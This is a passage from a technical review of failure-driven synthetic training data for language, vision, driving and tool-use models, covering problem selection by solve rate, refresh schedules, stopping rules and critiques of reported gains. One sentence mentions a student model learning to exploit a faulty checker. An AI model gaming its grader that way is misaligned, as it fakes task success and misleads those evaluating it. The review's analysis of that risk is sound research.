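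A sensible default is to start with problems that the student solves in two to six of eight attempts, then favour those with two to four successes as the student improves. Problems with a single success can come later, because lucky guesses and wrong reference answers are most common among them.

### How far to trust a solve rate

Eight attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty. A problem with a true solve rate of 10% has a 19% chance of being solved two to six times, and one with a true solve rate of 25% has a 37% chance of falling outside that range.

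Chakma and colleagues measured how this affects a list of hard problems. They tested a small model on 1,023 MATH problems and listed those with a solve rate of 10% or less. They then estimated how much two such lists would overlap if they came from separate attempts by the same model, with overlap defined as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Attempts per problem | Agreement between two lists |
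| --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| About 40 | 0.80 |
| About 242 (projected) | 0.90 |

The figures depend on how many problems lie near the cutoff, so they won't carry over exactly to another student. Agreement also depends on how attempts are combined. Counting 128 attempts together gave an agreement of 0.88, while splitting them into four groups of 32 and requiring a low score in every group gave 0.79. A pipeline that retests its failures should therefore add the new attempts to the old ones and score them all together.

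These errors may not matter much for training. Chakma and colleagues compared two unstable lists by removing each list's problems from the training set. Removing one list took out 5.0% of the useful signal and removing the other took out 27.6%, yet the trained models differed by less than a point. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size. Eight attempts per problem are probably enough to fill a training set with thousands of problems, because mistakes partly cancel out and later attempts correct them, but they are too few to show that the student can't solve a particular problem.

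### Adding to the original problems or replacing them

Liang and colleagues add their 40,000 synthetic problems to the original set. For the smaller students, the original set has 12,000 problems, so each one comes up about a quarter as often as it would in training on the originals alone. Lu and colleagues train only on synthetic problems. Both approaches raised scores, but neither paper compares the two on the same student.

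Mixing original problems with new ones mainly protects the student from the harm that training on new problems alone can do. Original problems usually have better-checked answers, and they cover topics in which the student had no failures. In the Logics-STEM experiments with supervised fine-tuning, adding earlier examples prevented most of the damage caused by training on new problems alone. *RoboCoEvo* (2026), a method for training robots on their own failures, samples original demonstrations and corrective examples in equal numbers to limit forgetting. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) draws 80% of each round's problems from the newest batch and 20% from a store of earlier ones.

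In GRPO, an old problem that the student always solves has no effect until the student starts to fail it, when it produces updates that correct the decline. Including a few such problems is a safeguard that takes little compute, since the only added work is the student's attempts at them.

Original and new problems can contribute to the updates in different proportions from their shares of the training set, because a problem affects the student only when its group of attempts gets mixed marks. Suppose half the problems in each step are originals and half are new. If 12% of the originals and 90% of the new problems produce mixed marks, the new problems supply 88% of the groups that affect the student. A researcher who wants the originals to influence training should choose ones that the student solves only some of the time, and should measure the mix by counting mixed groups instead of problems.

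### Continuing from a checkpoint or starting again

The main evidence for restarting is old and comes from supervised fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues found a smaller gap on CaseHOLD, the legal task, than the large one on GSM8K described earlier. LLM2LLM scored 64.5% on CaseHOLD with restarts and 60.5% without. Neither comparison isolates the effect of restarting, because the students trained without restarts also received fewer new examples (154 instead of 198 on CaseHOLD). Memorising the seeds is a serious risk when a model copies the same 100 solutions in every round.

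That risk is smaller in RLVR because the student writes new attempts each time. In SwS, continuing from the preliminary run's checkpoint also keeps the difficulty measurements valid. If training restarted from the base model, many problems chosen for a 25–75% solve rate would be too hard at first. So continuing is the better default for RLVR, though there is no controlled comparison. Restarting makes more sense if the earlier run taught the student something harmful, such as how to exploit a faulty checker.

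### Refreshing the problems

A problem chosen for its difficulty doesn't stay at that difficulty for long. Li and colleagues followed 270 GSM8K problems of medium difficulty through one ordinary GRPO run, and only 56 of them (20.7%) were still medium at the end. Another 104 problems from outside the original group had become medium, for a total of 160. Measurement error explains some of this movement, even with 32 attempts per problem, but the student had also improved. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports similar movement, with only around 20% of problems useful at a time, and concludes that filtering once before training is unreliable.

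Remeasuring difficulty takes almost no extra work for problems already in training, because the student's attempts at them are already graded. Problems outside the training set need new attempts. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a method for training software agents with reinforcement learning. Before each new phase, the method retests a random sample of the problems that the original model always or never solved, so problems that were once impossible can return to training.

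Many systems also discard uniform groups during training. SwS updates only on problems with a solve rate between 10% and 90%, which with eight attempts means at least one success and one failure. This keeps uniform groups out of the updates but doesn't save compute, since the student has to attempt each problem before its solve rate is known. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) instead predicts each problem's difficulty beforehand and skips those predicted to be useless.

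Writing new problems takes much more work than dropping old ones, so it should happen less often. *A-RSI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested when to write them, using a vision-language model trained on program-generated questions about charts and shapes. The system replaces its whole question pool when the training logs show that fewer questions still produce mixed rewards.

| Policy | New questions | Average of 11 benchmarks |
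| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | – | 57.77 |
| Replace the pool in each of eight periods | 3,200 | 60.64 |
| Replace it when the signal falls | 800 | 61.05 |

The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that waiting improves the student, but waiting needed only a quarter as many new questions. Keeping the old pool without new questions was worse, with an average of 58.35 after six periods, compared with 60.40 for replacement on demand. Liu and colleagues also tried choosing replacements by difficulty, which did no better than drawing them at random from the same types of question.

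None of this replaces diagnosis, since A-RSI draws from fixed templates and doesn't look for new weaknesses. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) provides the best evidence for repeating the diagnosis. It trains a model to recover from the openings of its own wrong attempts. Progress stalled on a fixed set of failures and resumed after the researchers collected new ones from the improved model. LLM2LLM also did better with repeated rounds than with a single round. Collecting new failures may also affect how varied the student's solutions remain, which is another reason to consider it.

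The evidence favors starting a new round when a set condition is met over following a fixed timetable, though a timetable is simple. *CoDA* (2026), which trains policies that choose actions, starts a new round when fewer than eight types of difficulty remain in its target range, or when progress stalls for 2,000 updates. For a language model, a reasonable time to start is when the model still gets a mix of right and wrong answers across attempts on fewer than half of the synthetic problems.

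### When to stop

The experiments with faulty labels and checkers showed that the training reward is a poor guide to progress, so a held-out set is a better way to decide when to stop. Lu and colleagues stop if the score on held-out synthetic problems falls and doesn't recover within ten further iterations. Those problems resemble the training data, though, so a decline on other kinds of problem could go unnoticed. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a model that operates computer software, describes a check on held-out tasks from several kinds of application. The score rose from 0.734 to 0.770 after 800 updates and was 0.762 after 1,000, so the developers kept the checkpoint from update 800. The drop of 0.008 may be chance, but the last 200 updates brought no visible benefit.

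Li and colleagues decide when to change the difficulty level with a rule that allows for chance variation in scores. Every 50 updates, they test the student on 128 problems reserved for the current level. If two checks in a row fail to beat the best score by more than 1.07 points, they go back to the best checkpoint and move to the next level. The same rule can end a run. The decision should not depend on the final benchmark.

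### A worked plan for a small run

The following illustrative plan assumes a student model that already follows instructions, 5,000 existing problems with trusted answers, and two stronger models, one to write problems and the other to answer them. The counts of problems that survive each stage are invented.

| Stage | Work | Result | Student attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve | Set aside 500 problems at random for validation | 4,500 left | 0 |
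| Diagnose | Try each of the 4,500 eight times | 3,300 always solved, 700 sometimes, 500 never | 36,000 |
| Retest | Try the 500 failures eight more times with twice the token limit | 400 still never solved | 4,000 |
| Check the seeds | Have a stronger model solve each failure up to four times, and read 30 failed attempts by hand | 320 seeds with a confirmed answer | 0 |
| Write | Write ten candidates per seed and remove unclear or unsolvable ones | 1,600 of 3,200 left | 0 |
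| Try | Have the student attempt each candidate eight times, and drop those with eight identical answers | 1,000 left | 12,800 |
| Label | Answer each one eight times with the second model, and require more than half to agree | 800 left | 0 |
| Select | Keep those the student solved two to six times | 500 new problems | 0 |
| Audit | Check 100 of the 500 by hand | Continue if no more than three are wrong | 0 |
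| Train | Run 100 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each | One trained student | 51,200 |
| Validate | Try the 500 reserved problems four times each, at the start and every 25 steps | Five scores | 10,000 |

Each training step would contain 32 new problems, 26 original problems that the student sometimes solves, and 6 that it always solves. Over 100 steps, each new problem would appear about six times. At step 50, the researchers would check the marks from the previous 25 steps. If the student still got mixed marks on fewer than half of the new problems, they would remove the ones it had mastered and repeat the diagnosis with the current checkpoint. They would stop early if two validation scores in a row failed to beat the best so far by more than one point.

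The student makes 114,000 attempts in total, 45% of them during training. Judging whether the new problems helped requires a comparison run on the original problems alone, which would add about 51,000 attempts plus its own validation.

Selecting the final 500 problems is the stage most likely to go wrong. If only 100 survive, the fix depends on the candidates' success counts. Easier variants or hints would help if many candidates had no successes, and harder variants would help if many had eight. Accepting problems with one success as well would fill the training set faster, but would let in more wrong answers.

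## Using the method for documents, images, driving and tool use

Outside mathematics and code, a problem can be a scanned page, a photograph, a road scene or a long task an agent carries out with software tools. The biggest difference is how researchers get correct labels, because many of these tasks have no short answer to compare against and no test suite to run.

Four systems apply the method to these tasks. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model that turns images of pages into text, tables and formulas. In an Intel-led study, *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), Stan, Aflalo and colleagues worked on questions about pictures. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained driving models to cope with hidden pedestrians in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. In *CURATEEVO* (2026), Wang, Zhang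 and colleagues trained agents to use tools.

| System | What counts as a failure | Held fixed | Varied | Source of the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* | The output differs from a verified transcription | The difficult feature, such as merged cells | Text, fonts, layout, image quality | The code that draws the page |
| Stan and colleagues | The student is wrong and GPT-4o is right | The kind of reasoning, and sometimes the picture | The question, and often the picture | GPT-4o |
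| Luo and colleagues | The planned path hits the pedestrian | The type of event | People, vehicles, positions, timing | A rule-based driver |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent fails a development task | The collection of recorded runs | The code that selects and edits them | Recorded runs and language models |

### Pages drawn from code

Suppose a shop's price list has a cell marked "Coats" that spans two rows, one for wool coats and one for raincoats. A model that mishandles merged cells might shift the second row one column to the left. A useful variant could be a train timetable in which "Monday" spans two rows, in another font and slightly blurred. If a program draws the timetable from HTML, the code behind web pages, the correct transcription is already available because the HTML records the merged cell.

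The Xiaomi pipeline searches real text, tables and formulas for examples the student model gets wrong. It picks examples on which eight other models largely agree but the student's answers vary between attempts. It then compares the student's answers with verified transcriptions to confirm the errors. An AI agent rebuilds each failed example, compares the result with the original, and generates variants that keep the original's difficulty. Automatic checks reject variants whose picture and label don't match.

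This search can miss mistakes that a model makes every time. The student that always answers £50 to the coat problem would look consistent, so the problem would never enter the pool. Comparing a random sample of consistent answers with the verified transcriptions would show how common these errors are.

The pipeline's tests are better designed. Before anyone analyses the errors, the pipeline divides the examples by source document into a training part and a frozen hard set. Near-duplicates and variants stay on the same side as their source. The agent mixes each batch of variants with ordinary data, fine-tunes the model, and tests it on the frozen set and on a regression set that covers other skills. The agent then accepts the recipe, adjusts it, or returns to the diagnosis. Since the frozen set guides these choices, final scores have to come from other data.

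The finished model scores 96.83 on OmniDocBench v1.6, a benchmark of 1,651 pages, up from 72.21 for the model it started from. But it trained on about 170 million examples in several stages, and no experiment removes the failure-driven variants, so the gain from them could be large or close to zero.

Other document systems use similar methods. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) describes grouping failures with similar typography and structure, then writing HTML templates for each group. In *Enhancing Large Multimodal Models in Key Information Extraction via Scene-Aware Document Synthesis* (2026), people annotate the failed pages before an agent turns them into templates. The annotation makes sense for information extraction because HTML contains the text on an invoice but doesn't show which of two dates is the due date.

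### Questions about pictures

Stan and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B as the student and GPT-4o as the teacher. They counted a student's error as a failure only if the teacher answered the same question correctly. This screened out most wrong stored answers, much like the safeguard Lu and colleagues used. Stan and colleagues then gave the teacher the picture, the question, the right answer and the student's wrong answer. The teacher explained the mistake and proposed new questions that need similar reasoning.

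Image generators often garble text and misplace objects, so for infographics and science questions, the teacher kept the original picture and wrote ten new questions about it. For OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, the teacher wrote ten picture descriptions, each with a question and answer. An image generator made ten images from each description, so each failure produced 100 examples.

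A generated picture may not match its description. If the description calls for three dogs and the generator draws four, the stored answer "three" is wrong. GPT-4o therefore graded every example and kept only those it rated fully correct. It rejected 29% of the OK-VQA examples and 81% of the VizWiz examples that had generated pictures. VizWiz is based on photographs taken by visually impaired people. Three of the researchers also checked 200 examples by hand and rated the answers' correctness at 2.78 out of 3 on average.

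| Benchmark | No added data | Added real examples | Same number of synthetic examples | Largest synthetic set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OK-VQA | 57.0 | 54.3 | 61.3 | 61.5 |
| ScienceQA | 70.7 | 70.0 | 71.8 | 73.0 |
| InfoVQA | 26.7 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 34.3 |

*Accuracy (%) after supervised fine-tuning.*

On OK-VQA, 9,009 synthetic examples made from only 607 failures beat the same number of real ones, but the real examples were easy to beat because they lowered the score. The study also has no matching set of questions that GPT-4o generated without the failures as input, so some of the gain may come from using GPT-4o at all rather than from using the failures.

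In another experiment, Stan and colleagues added 10,579 examples aimed at object-recognition failures. Accuracy on a two-way pet recognition task rose from 39.6% to 96.4%, while three of the other five recognition tasks changed by less than a point. The starting score was below the 50% expected from guessing, so the student may have favoured one answer or handled the answer format incorrectly. If so, much of the jump came from fixing that problem.

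Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Blind Spots to Gains*, compared training with and without a diagnosis. Before each round, their system tests the student on 200 questions covering twelve kinds of picture, then writes more questions for the kinds where the student does badly. AI agents search the web for suitable pictures, edit them if necessary, and check the questions and answers. After three rounds of RLVR, accuracy on CharXiv, a chart benchmark, rose from 36.8% to 40.9% with the diagnosis, but ended at 36.7% without it. On MathVision, a visual mathematics benchmark, the difference was only half a point.

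The diagnosis is rough because only 200 questions are divided among twelve categories. Each category has about 17 questions on average, so one extra mistake can change its error rate by about six points.

### A pedestrian behind a parked vehicle

Luo and colleagues wanted to train a driving model to handle a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, which their driving records didn't contain. They rebuilt 140 recorded street scenes in 3D and inserted the vehicle and the pedestrian. Their model has to plan a path, unlike the car detector that Dreossi and colleagues trained on generated scenes.

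A rule-based driver supplies the correct path. It slows to 4 metres per second before reaching the parked vehicle, starts braking half a second after the pedestrian appears, and moves off once the way is clear. The student learns to produce this path from camera images. Each scene also has a control version with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian, where the car should slow down and keep going.

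The difficulty of a scene depends on the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to reach the pedestrian at its current speed. Luo and colleagues divide scenes into four groups by this time and test 50 development scenes from each. If the model fails a share $m(b)$ of the scenes in group $b$, that group's share of the next round is

$$q(b) = \frac{\max(m(b),\ 0.05)}{\sum_{b'} \max(m(b'),\ 0.05)}$$

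Each round after the first has 400 new scenes. The failure rates in this worked round are invented.

| Time to collision | Failure rate | Weight | Share of new scenes | New scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.10–1.15 seconds | 60% | 0.60 | 48% | 192 |
| 1.15–1.35 seconds | 40% | 0.40 | 32% | 128 |
| 1.35–1.60 seconds | 20% | 0.20 | 16% | 64 |
| 1.60–2.00 seconds | 2% | 0.05 | 4% | 16 |

The weights add up to 1.25, so the hardest group gets 0.60/1.25 = 48% of the scenes. The minimum weight of 0.05 keeps a few easy scenes in the mix. SwS uses a similar rule without a minimum weight.

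After the model trains on these scenes, the researchers measure its failure rates again. If the rates have fallen to 30%, 10%, 4% and 0%, the weights become 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the groups get 240, 80, 40 and 40 scenes. The easiest group's allocation more than doubles even though the model no longer fails there. At this stage, a lower minimum weight or fewer scenes per round would waste less effort.

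Five rounds raised the share of planned paths without a collision from 39.0% to 76.5% for the model ReCogDrive and from 26.1% to 57.9% for the model AutoVLA. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of training, ReCogDrive reached 75.1% with updated quotas, 72.3% with quotas frozen after the first round, and 69.1% with equal quotas. The 95% interval for updated quotas, 71.5% to 78.7%, includes the frozen-quota result but not the equal-quota result, so there is stronger evidence for basing quotas on failure rates than for updating them every round.

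Without the control scenes in training, ReCogDrive mostly learned to brake whether or not anyone was there. Its collision-free share rose to 94.4%, but its planned paths in the control scenes shrank from 67% to 22% of the length of the rule-based driver's.

Good plans also didn't guarantee good driving. The figures above come from plans made at fixed points along the rule-based driver's route. When AutoVLA controlled the simulated car itself, it hit the pedestrian in 35.6% of runs before training and 74.9% after. A likely reason is that its small errors took it into positions the training data didn't cover. Luo and colleagues then let the model drive, recorded where it went, and trained it on the rule-based driver's corrections from those positions. Collisions fell to 12.3% of runs.

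On a real vehicle, ReCogDrive passed a pedestrian dummy safely in one of five trials before training, four of five after the first kind of training, and two of five with the additional corrections. Five trials are too few to rank the versions, but they provide no evidence that the last version's better simulator result extends to real driving.

### When no simple rule gives the right action

A rule-based driver works because slowing down, stopping and moving off are easy to specify, but how to pick up an awkward object is harder to specify. *Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to examine a robot model's failed attempts in simulation. The agent finds where each attempt went wrong and writes a program to finish the task from that point. The simulator then checks whether the program succeeds.

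Training the model on these corrections and its own successes raised its success rate on ten tasks from 79.4% to 87.8%. Training it on its successes alone raised the rate to 81.4%. On three other tasks that it had always failed, its success rate reached 30%.

### Tool use: changing the code that prepares the data

CurateEvo uses a program to turn a fixed collection of recorded agent runs into training data. It trains an agent on the data, tests the agent on held-out development tasks, and uses the failures to rewrite the program. A language model first reads each failed run and lists one to three shortcomings, each in three parts. An entry for a hypothetical travel-booking agent might look like this.

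| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| What failed | The agent keeps using the first booking after the customer switches to the second |
| Evidence | In its sixth step, it cancels the first booking |
| Change to the data code | Keep more runs in which the active booking changes, and write additional ones |

A coding agent then edits the program. It can add synthetic runs, remove misleading ones, or rewrite weak ones, and it makes a second set of edits to cut repetition. Training restarts from the same base model each time, and the system undoes edits that don't improve a score combining performance and data size. Wang and colleagues call one recurring weakness "state binding drift", which covers mistakes like the one in the table. Another weakness is repeating a tool call that has already failed.

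This approach can fix faults in the existing data that adding new problems would not fix. For example, if many recorded runs show an agent repeating failed calls, removing those runs may help more than adding a few good ones.

With Qwen3-4B as the base model, CurateEvo scored 56.7%, 52.4% and 41.9% on three tool-use benchmarks. It beat the best competing method on each benchmark by an average of 3.2 points, even though some competitors used a model twice the size. Leaving out the failure-driven edits lowered performance by about seven points, far more than the variation between repeated runs.

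CurateEvo also gives the agent a memory bank to consult during the test, and any gain from that isn't an effect of training. Without the memory bank, the average was 47.6%, only 0.4 points above the best competing scores.

Wang and colleagues state that the three benchmarks were not used in revising the code. Yet the development scores they report rise from 24.2 to 50.3, which are also the average test scores without curation and with the final method. The development scores for their second data collection match the test averages too. The graph may be mislabelled, but if the benchmarks were used in the revisions, the reported gains are too high.

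*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* compares untargeted with failure-guided synthesis, which CurateEvo does not. Adding synthetic examples based on randomly chosen training examples lowered the average score on eight benchmarks by 1.8 points. Using a record of past failures to guide the writing of examples then raised it by 5.9 points. One of the eight benchmarks is AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, so the result is some evidence that targeting failures also helps with tool use.

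### How far the labels can be trusted

Rendered pages have the most reliable labels. Even if an agent misreads a price of £48 as £43 while rebuilding a page, the new page and its label both show £43. A label can still be wrong if the image is missing something in the code, such as a word that runs off the edge, so the rendering checks are still necessary.

A simulator can reliably detect whether a car hit a pedestrian, but the quality of the training label depends on the rule that produces it. The rule-based driver slows down near every parked vehicle, and this is mostly what the driving models learned. The share of test scenes in which ReCogDrive planned clearly harder braking once the pedestrian appeared rose from 4.5% to only 18.5%. The pedestrians in these scenes also walk in a straight line at a constant speed, so drawing more scenes from the same template won't cover a child who stops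 halfway or turns back.

The same limit applies to documents. *WeVisDoc* (2026), a report on another page-reading model, recommends collecting real data or extending the generator when it can't produce the structure that a failure calls for. A pipeline should therefore keep a list of failures that its templates can't reproduce, because otherwise it will keep generating training problems for the weaknesses that are easiest to render.

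Tool-use tasks vary more in how easily their results can be checked. In a simulated booking system, a program can check whether the right reservation changed, even if the agent took an unexpected route. A recorded conversation with a real user usually has no such check, and a request for "a good hotel near the station" has many acceptable results. Language models then have to judge the runs, and they can all make the same mistake, as they can when labeling mathematics problems. It makes sense to build new tool-use tasks in a system with a checkable final state wherever possible, and to have people review a sample of the rest.

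## Judging whether targeting caused the gain

A student model often scores higher after training on problems written from its failures, but targeting those failures may have contributed little to the gain. The student trained on more problems. A stronger model usually wrote the problems or supplied the answers, and some of its knowledge may have passed to the student. A filter kept the problems at a useful difficulty. If these three changes explain the whole gain, a pipeline could skip diagnosing failures and write problems from random seeds.

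Separating the causes takes a series of training runs that add one change at a time. The scores in this example are invented.

| Training problems | What the row adds | Test score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 originals | – | 50 |
| Originals plus 1,000 more human-written problems | More problems | 52 |
| Originals plus 1,000 that a teacher writes and answers, starting from random seeds | The teacher's knowledge | 53 |
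| The same, keeping only problems the student solves two to six times in eight | Better difficulty | 55 |
| Originals plus 1,000 from the same teacher and filter, starting from failures | Aim at the weakness | 56 |

All five runs need the same number of training updates. A paper that reported only the first and last rows would show a six-point gain, of which targeting contributed one point.

*When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) has a useful design for the first step. It fixes the total number of fine-tuning examples and varies what they consist of. For instance, 8,000 examples could be 4,000 real questions with two solutions each, or 1,000 with eight solutions each. Training sets that include new synthetic questions are then compared with these at the same total.

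The last step in the table still changes both which skills the problems cover and how evenly they are spread across skills. Problems written from failures are concentrated on a few skills, while those written from random seeds are more spread out. Suppose the targeted set has 600 problems on percentages, 300 on ratios and 100 on areas. A stricter control would keep those counts but shuffle which skill gets which, with perhaps 600 on areas, 300 on percentages and 100 on ratios. If the student does equally well with the shuffled set, diagnosing its failures added nothing to the gain.

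### The headline gains of SwS

Liang and colleagues report that SwS raised average scores on eight benchmarks by 10.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter student and 7.7 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Their baseline continued training from the same checkpoint for the same number of steps, using only the original problems. This controls only for the length of training, so the gains combine the effects of all four causes.

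The baseline was also easy to beat. In 600 steps of 1,024 problems, the smaller baseline student went through its 12,000 problems about 51 times, on top of about 17 passes in the preliminary run. With 40,000 synthetic problems added, the same number of steps made only about 12 passes, so almost any supply of fresh problems might have helped.

The averages also include two AIME exams of 30 problems each, scored on a single attempt per problem. On AIME 2025, the 32-billion-parameter baseline solved two problems (6.7%), although it averaged 24.6% over 32 attempts. A score that low would occur in about 1% of runs. The SwS student scored 40.0% on its single run and averaged 31.8% over 32, so its lead was 33.3 points on the single run but 7.2 points over 32. The single-run lead contributes 4.2 of the 7.7 points in the headline gain.

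The paper's 32-run AIME scores allow a fairer average.

| Student | Reported gain | Gain with 32-run AIME scores | Gain on the five larger benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 7 billion | 10.0 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| 32 billion | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The last column excludes AIME and AMC23. AMC23 has 40 competition problems, which each student also attempted once, and the 7-billion-parameter student solved nine more of them than its baseline. The true gain for the two larger students is probably closer to four to six points, which is still substantial.

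Other researchers trained Open-Reasoner-7B from the same base model on human-labelled problems. It trails the SwS student by 3.4 points in the paper's averages, but by only 0.8 when the averages use the 32-run AIME scores. At 32 billion parameters, the SwS student still leads the corresponding Open-Reasoner model by 7.7 points. The training recipes differ in other ways, so neither gap measures the effect of targeting.

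Liang and colleagues also looked at the training problems that the 7-billion-parameter student had consistently failed. After SwS training, it solved up to 20% more of them in intermediate algebra and 5% more in geometry and precalculus, its weakest topics, than after further training on the original problems. This was despite each original problem coming up about a quarter as often in SwS training. Lucky second attempts can't explain the difference, because both versions of the student started with the same failures. But both also trained on these problems, so the comparison doesn't measure performance on unseen ones. Untargeted new problems might also have had the same effect.

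### Gains that follow the teacher's strengths

One way to look for the teacher's influence is to examine the SwS experiment in which a model weaker than the student supplied the reference answers. That model was weaker only in general, however, and it scored higher than the student in six of the seven branches of mathematics that Liang and colleagues list.

| Branch | Student's score before | Answering model's lead | Student's gain |
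| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting and probability | 71.2 | +10.2 | +9.2 |
| Precalculus | 63.2 | +8.0 | +11.4 |
| Number theory | 86.4 | +6.6 | +8.7 |
| Intermediate algebra | 58.7 | +5.6 | +5.7 |
| Algebra | 93.8 | +1.7 | +3.9 |
| Prealgebra | 87.7 | +0.5 | +2.8 |
| Geometry | 66.8 | −3.8 | +0.7 |

The student's gains follow the answering model's lead over it almost exactly, and follow its own weaknesses much less closely. Geometry was the student's third-weakest branch but improved least, while number theory started at 86.4% and gained almost nine points.

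This is only suggestive, because there are only seven branches and both columns of differences subtract the same starting score, which tends to make them move together. A student trained on untargeted problems with the same answering model might show the same pattern, which is why the control for the teacher's knowledge matters. Still, a gain in a weak topic is poor evidence for targeting if the teacher is good at that topic.

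### Choosing existing problems by weakness

SwS comes closest to isolating the effect of targeting in an experiment that uses existing problems instead of writing new ones. Liang and colleagues took the 915 MATH-12k problems flagged as weaknesses and searched Big-Math, a large problem collection, for the problems with the closest embeddings in each topic. They added 40,000 of these to the original set and trained a 7-billion-parameter student. A second student received 40,000 Big-Math problems picked at random.

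The student trained on weakness-matched problems did better on all the benchmarks and on the competition problems alone. Both students had the same number of added problems from the same source, so neither the number of problems nor a teacher's knowledge explains the difference.

The advantage of the matched problems might come from their difficulty, though. The student trained on random problems quickly learned to solve them on every attempt, after which GRPO could no longer use them. The matched problems stayed challenging for longer. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the matched problems fit the student's weaknesses, but problems that resemble hard problems also tend to be hard. Training a third student on random problems with the same spread of solve rates as the matched ones would show how much of the advantage remains when difficulty is equal.

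### Diagnosis and novelty in STAT

Among the mathematics studies, He et al. have the best controls. They fine-tuned three student models on six sets of 9,500 question-and-answer pairs, and the same teacher model or a closely related one wrote all the solutions.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training questions | 31.7 | 39.9 | 17.7 |
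| Only the hardest two levels | 33.3 | 40.1 | 17.8 |
| Existing questions, similar to failed ones | 32.8 | 41.6 | 17.8 |
| New questions, similar to failed ones | 33.0 | 41.6 | 18.8 |
| Existing questions, by missing skill | 36.5 | 44.1 | 20.7 |
| New questions, by missing skill | 37.2 | 44.6 | 20.4 |

*Average score (%) across nine sets of mathematics problems.*

The first row already includes the teacher's solutions, and the second adds difficulty, which helped by at most 1.6 points. In this experiment, diagnosing missing skills mattered much more than writing new questions. In the last four rows, using missing skills instead of similarity added 3.0 points on average across the three students, while writing new questions instead of selecting existing ones added about 0.4.

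The size of the effect depends partly on the AIME exams, where He and colleagues report pass@64. For the larger Llama student, training on new questions based on missing skills beat training on new questions based on similarity by 4.2 points, and six AIME problems account for just over half of that difference. Without the two AIME exams, the average benefit of using missing skills falls to 2.2 points and the benefit of writing new questions rises to 0.7, so the benefit of using missing skills is still the larger of the two, but by a smaller margin.

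Writing problems by missing skill still beat writing them by similarity after He et al. gave every student a round of GRPO on the ordinary MATH training set. The leads were 3.8, 3.0 and 4.2 points, calculated from the individual benchmark scores.

There is some evidence that the targeted skills improved. On the ten skills that the smallest student most often lacked, both versions of STAT beat the other training sets, with gains of more than ten points on five of them. Some of the other training sets made the student worse at algebraic manipulation and modular arithmetic.

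The experiment can't show that the student's own profile was necessary. The profiles concentrate on basic algebra, and extra algebra problems might help any small model. With these students, using a shuffled profile would be a better test than training each student on the questions chosen for another. The three profiles share most of their top skills, so swapping questions would reveal little unless the researchers first found students with clearly different weaknesses.

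### Easier seeds in SvS

SvS normally uses seed problems that the student solves between one and four times in eight attempts. Liang and colleagues also tried easier seeds, which the student solved between three and six times. Average pass@1 on six benchmarks was 27.9% with the harder seeds, 22.8% with the easier ones, and 22.5% with ordinary RLVR, so the easier seeds added almost nothing.

This comparison controls well for the extra work of writing and solving new problems, which both versions include. But it compares levels of difficulty and doesn't identify a missing skill. A student model may solve a problem in only two of eight attempts because the model has a specific weakness or because the problem has many steps.

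The result also looks different when the two exams used to choose the checkpoints are separated from the rest.

| Training | AIME 2024 and 2025 | Four other benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLVR | 29.4 | 19.1 |
| Longer RLVR | 31.5 | 21.2 |
| SvS with easier seeds | 29.5 | 19.4 |
| SvS | 39.9 | 22.0 |

*Average pass@1 (%), calculated from the scores for each benchmark.*

Harder seeds led easier ones by about ten points on AIME but by only 2.6 on the other four benchmarks. On those four, SvS was less than a point ahead of longer RLVR. At pass@32, it fell slightly behind giving the student more attempts at the hard problems, scoring 45.6% against 46.7%. Choosing checkpoints by AIME scores probably didn't create a ten-point lead, since every method benefited from the same choice. SvS may suit AIME particularly well. The results on the other four benchmarks are a better guide to how well it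 would work elsewhere.

### LLM2LLM against other data

The older comparisons by Lee and colleagues include more real data as a control, which later work often lacks. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a few seeds plus added examples, comparing several sources with about the same number of examples from each. One source, EDA, swaps, inserts and deletes words in the seeds. Another, AugGPT, has the same teacher write variants of every seed, whether or not the student fails it.

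| Task | Seeds | Seeds only | EDA | AugGPT | More real data | LLM2LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 100 | 1.6 | 15.2 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| CaseHOLD | 100 | 28.8 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 37.1 | 64.5 |
| SNIPS | 70 | 60.1 | 91.4 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| TREC | 60 | 26.2 | 72.4 | 32.8 | 89.2 | 78.8 |
| SST-2 | 20 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 88.1 | 72.9 | 92.7 |

*Test accuracy (%). SNIPS sorts requests to a voice assistant, TREC sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, and SST-2 sorts film reviews into positive and negative.*

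The comparison closest to a test of targeting is between LLM2LLM and AugGPT, and LLM2LLM did better on all five tasks. However, AugGPT writes its examples in one round. With only one round, LLM2LLM scored 16.3% on GSM8K, below AugGPT's 18.1%, so its advantage on GSM8K came with the repeated rounds. The proper control would be to write untargeted examples over ten rounds.

On TREC, 138 real examples beat 135 synthetic ones by more than ten points. When more real examples are easy to collect, any synthetic method should have to outperform adding them.

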